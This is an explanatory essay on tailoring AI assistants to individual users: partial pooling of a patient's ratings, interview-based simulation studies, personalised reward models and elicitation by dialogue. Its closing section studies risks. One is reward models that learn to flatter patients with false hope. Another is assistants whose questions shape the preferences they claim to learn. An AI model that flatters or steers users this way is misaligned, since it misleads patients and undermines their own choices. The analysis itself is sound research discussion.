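Suppose patients rate sample conversations on a scale where positive numbers mean they want the survival figure in the first conversation and negative numbers mean they want it later. The average across all patients is +1. Bashir has given n ratings, which average −3. The estimate of his preference is

w × (his average) + (1 − w) × (population average), with w = ns / (ns + v).

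Here s is the variance in real preferences between people, and v is the variance of one person's answers around his own preference. The formula weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. The population average has an error variance of s when used as a guess about a randomly chosen patient. The average of n of the patient's own answers has an error variance of v/n. Weighting the two averages in the ratio 1/s to n/v gives w.

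Let s be 4 and v be 16, and suppose that Bashir's average stays at −3 however many ratings he gives.

| Ratings from Bashir | Weight on his average | Estimate | Chance that he wants the figure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 24% |
| 16 | 0.8 | −2.2 | under 1% |

After one rating, the estimate is still positive, so an assistant that acted on it would follow the majority against the only thing Bashir has told it. This is statistically defensible because ratings here are so noisy that slightly more than half of the patients whose first rating is −3 do want the figure now. A second rating of −3 would turn the estimate negative.

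But the assistant doesn't have to act on the estimate alone. At 54%, the odds are close to even, so it should wait or ask Bashir what he wants. Wrongly sharing the figure is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the assistant can supply a withheld figure a minute later, but Bashir can't unhear one he didn't want.

A person's own answers deserve more weight on subjects where people differ a lot, because s is larger there. The weight of a person's first answer is s/(s + v), the share of disagreement that lasts, so the retest that separates real differences from noise also measures it. This weight also depends on how the assistant asks. If a plain question reduced v from 16 to 1, a single answer would get a weight of 0.8, as much as sixteen of the noisy ratings together. Bashir's sentence "no numbers in the first conversation" is probably a low-noise answer of that kind.

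Whatever the weight, the result is still a prediction and not Bashir's consent.

### Biased answers and split populations

The formula assumes that a person's answers are right on average. If Bashir gives high ratings because wanting the figure seems brave, each new rating repeats the error, and sixteen of them make the assistant more certain of the wrong conclusion.

The formula also works best if people's preferences form a single bell-shaped curve. Suppose 80% of patients have a preference of +2 and the other 20% are at −3. The average is still +1 and the variance 4, so the formula gives the same estimates. After four ratings it estimates Bashir's preference at −1, although no patient is near −1. An assistant that acted on that estimate might mention the median briefly and then change the subject, which would suit neither group.

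A model that included the two groups would instead calculate how likely Bashir is to belong to each. After one rating of −3, the chance that he belongs to the smaller group is 35%. After four ratings averaging −3, it is 85%. After sixteen, it is close to 100%, while the simple formula would still shift its estimate of his preferences towards the majority's.

Even when the groups are known, people with rare preferences have to repeat themselves more before a statistical model reflects those preferences. If only 1% of patients were at −3, Bashir would need to give six such ratings, instead of two, before the model put the probability that he belonged with them above 50%. A direct question helps people with rare preferences most, because one clear answer can outweigh the low starting probability.

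### Interviews against demographic traits

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how much a person's own words add to a model's information about her, beyond her demographic traits. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, which includes questions on subjects such as religion, family and politics, and took it again two weeks later.

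A language model then received different information about each person and predicted their answers to survey questions the researchers had held back. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of these predictions.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
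| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their demographic traits worked little better than giving everyone the most common answer. When the model had only those traits, its predictions matched the person's actual answers 61% of the time and matched its predictions for someone it knew nothing about 75% of the time. When it had the interview and survey answers, those figures were 73% and 64%.

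In a further comparison relevant to partial pooling, Park and colleagues gave the interviews and survey answers to a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 69.0%. When they also trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, it scored 75.2%. With the same training but only demographic traits as input, it scored 62.2%. Training on other people's answers therefore added about six points when the model also had the person's own words, but it couldn't replace those words.

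Longer interviews bring diminishing returns, as the formula suggests. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, and the interviews kept about three quarters of their advantage over demographic traits.

That advantage is smaller than the one people often cite. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts accuracy at about 85% for interviews and 70% for demographic traits, measured as a share of people's consistency with themselves. The current figures on the same measure are 87% and 76%.

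Personal testimony is also a limited guide to behaviour. In five economic games with real money, interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 using demographic traits and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. A patient's account of how she handles bad news may likewise be a poor guide to how she will react. Survey answers about religion or politics are only indirect evidence of what people want from an AI.

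### Reward models that learn from a few choices

An assistant that learns from choices between replies needs a reward model that can adapt to one person without forgetting everyone else. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build one that works much like partial pooling. It scores a reply y to a request x for user i as

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y).

As with Barreto and colleagues' reward features, all users share the scoring functions φ and only the weights are personal. Every new user starts with the same weights and keeps them until she makes choices. The model then moves the weights a few small steps in the direction that best fits those choices, so a user with unusual choices ends up with different weights. During training, the model adapts the starting weights to some of each user's choices, predicts the rest, and adjusts the shared starting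 weights so that the adapted versions predict better.

Cai and colleagues also give users more weight in training when the model predicts their choices badly, because a model trained for average success tends to neglect people with uncommon needs. However, a user can be hard to predict because she is unusual or because she clicks carelessly, and only repeated answers from her can show which. This method may therefore give careless answers more weight, whereas the partial-pooling formula gives them less.

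*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several such models with a pooled one. The table shows how often each predicted the choices of real people who weren't in the training data but had supplied a few examples.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Cai and colleagues' model | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 70.1% | 81.0% |

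Personal models clearly helped with the summaries. On Chatbot Arena, where each new user had supplied 12 comparisons, only PerSPL beat pooling by more than a fraction of a point, and Cai and colleagues' model did slightly worse than pooling. Results varied by about two or three points between runs, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. Two other personalised methods, VPL and PAL, scored only 62% and 58%, but they ran on much smaller language models, so their scores are weak evidence about personalisation itself.

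To supplement a user's few choices, PerSPL predicts which replies she would like from a large pool that nobody has judged, then trains on its most confident predictions as if they were her own judgements. This requires scores that are comparable across requests, which ordinary training on pairs doesn't provide. A model might score two replies to one request 101 and 100, and two replies to another request 1 and 0. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but the rejected reply to the first request scores far above the preferred reply to the second. PerSPL pushes the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

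The centring can mislead when both replies are poor, because it still gives the better one a score above zero. A hospital using this method should also keep its guesses about Bashir separate from his own choices.

Other work addresses the same shortage of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights for a new user instead of a single set, which could help an assistant recognise when it needs to ask. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports good results for new users with short histories. However, three AI models judged which replies would suit each user in that test, so the results show agreement with those models and not necessarily with the users.

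### What one person means by "respectful"

Conversation can also replace some of the missing choices. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people at their university to teach an AI what counts as respectful behaviour. Participants watched a blue figure, which had three other figures as neighbours, move around a grid of four orchards, picking apples and sometimes collecting rubbish.

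The system first chose a few varied examples and asked the participant to explain whether the blue figure was being respectful. A language model guessed which features she was basing her answers on, such as whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others she might consider. She could accept or reject these and revise her explanations. The system then asked about the case it was least sure of. After about 16 minutes, the language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

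Participants used twelve features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. One person cared only about whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, while others used seven features, including whether it collected rubbish before taking an apple. The dialogue-based models matched participants' later judgements 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Small neural networks, each trained on 30 judgements from one participant, scored 59%, and a collective network trained on all 630 judgements scored 48%.

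Disagreement can't fully explain the collective network's failure, though Blair and colleagues take that failure as evidence that people's definitions of respect really differ. Participants agreed more often than chance would produce (kappa was 0.34), so a good collective model would have learned what their definitions had in common and beaten 50%. The network was probably too weak or had too few examples.

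In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They agreed with each other more than people in the first study did (kappa was 0.46), and pooling worked better. When the networks received a list of each scenario's features, individual models scored 79% and the collective one 77%. When they received pictures, which are harder to learn from, individual models fell to 67% while the collective one stayed at 77%. This fits the partial-pooling formula, in which other people's answers help most when people are alike and one person's data doesn't predict their preferences well. Neither study tried mixing individual and collective learning, which might have beaten either one alone.

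The dialogue-based models scored 65% in the second study, below all the networks, although a figure caption in the paper says they consistently did better. The dialogue-based models had only six examples per person, compared with 30 for the networks.

Reflection seemed to help in both studies. Without that part of the conversation, accuracy fell from 68% to 59% in the first study and from 65% to 53% in the second. But participants gave their test judgements after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The version without reflection was therefore predicting people's new views from their old explanations. This may account for some of the gain in the first study, where a third of the participants revised their explanations. It is less likely to explain the gain in the second, where only one of the nine did, though nine people are too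 few to be sure. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) also acknowledge in a later account, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, that their participants were fairly alike, so the results may not hold for other people or values.

### Asking when choices and reasons conflict

A patient might keep choosing replies without figures and then write that honesty matters to her above all. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) looked for such conflicts in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. The researchers used the choices and explanations to estimate how each person ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting the landscape.

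The method starts with a general table of which values support which policy, based on everyone's explanations, and then corrects it for each person. Suppose someone gives points to a policy under which the municipality takes the lead. The table links this policy to both cost and leadership, but she mentions only leadership. If her points alone would rank cost above leadership, the method stops counting her support for that policy as a sign that she cares about cost.

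Liscio and colleagues trust a person's explanation over their choice because of an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He argues that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding, so the values behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation. This is sensible for considered choices, but people also leave out reasons that seem too obvious to mention and invent respectable ones afterwards.

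To test the method, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and compared pairs of values. Rankings that combined choices with explanations matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as rankings from choices alone. This figure covers only the 122 of 269 comparisons on which the evaluators agreed. Rankings from choices alone were also a weak baseline, because the general table linked cost to all six policies and so they put cost first for everyone. Rankings from explanations alone did almost as well as the combination.

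Liscio and colleagues then considered whom to ask for clarification. Their strategy picks the people whose choices seem to differ most from their explanations and checks whether the software has interpreted their words correctly. They simulated the replies using annotators' existing labels rather than asking participants. The strategy did no better than picking people at random.

One likely reason is that it tended to select people who had written little. A short explanation mentions few values and leaves the rest tied, and the method counted the difference between those ties and the full ranking from the person's choices as a large conflict. Missing explanations and real conflicts are both good reasons to ask, but they call for different questions. The assistant should ask a patient who has explained nothing an open question about what matters to her, but if her words and choices conflict,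 it should describe the conflict so that she can say whether it misread her, she has changed her mind, or she wants honesty without the figure.

### The costs of knowing someone well

The more an assistant knows about a person, the more there is to leak or misuse. Park and colleagues' interviewer asked about childhood, family and the arrests of relatives, so the transcripts contain facts about people who never agreed to take part. Their results suggest that a hospital could take short notes and delete the recording, since bullet-point summaries gave an accuracy of 68.7%, almost as good as full transcripts. Cai and colleagues' method could store even less, because a person's entry is only a set of weights. But a patient can't read or correct a list of weights. She could check written notes, though a stranger who obtained them could understand them too.

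Flattery is a second drawback. If a patient reliably prefers the reply that makes her chances sound best, a reward model that fits her choices perfectly will reward false hope. A model trained on many people's judgements can learn to flatter too, but flattery that pleases one person and annoys others partly cancels out. Personalisation removes that protection, though a developer can restore some of it by letting the patient's answers control the tone, order and timing of what the assistant says while medical evidence alone determines what it presents as true.

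The hardest drawback to measure is that asking can influence the preferences themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence for Armstrong's concern that asking about a preference can create it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, more people favoured a medical treatment when the description gave survival rates than when it gave the equivalent death rates. An assistant that asks whether a patient wants to know her chances of surviving may therefore get a different answer from one that asks about her chances of dying.

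Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice can change what a person wants, most often when her original preference was weak or uncertain. This is a particular problem for partial pooling. A newly diagnosed patient may have no settled view about survival figures, and because she has given few answers, the assistant treats her much like the average patient. If she gets used to this and later says she prefers it, her answers will seem to confirm the original estimate. Accuracy tests can't detect this, because a model can predict her answers well even if it changed her preferences instead of learning them.

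Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems by how they affect the development of people's preferences. For example, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should be free of manipulation. Since a system can also shape what people endorse, a hospital would get better evidence from an experiment with patients who have expressed no preference. It could choose at random whether the assistant begins by offering figures or by offering to wait, then ask the patients some weeks later which opening they would rather have had. If most preferred the one they got, the assistant would be creating part of the apparent agreement.
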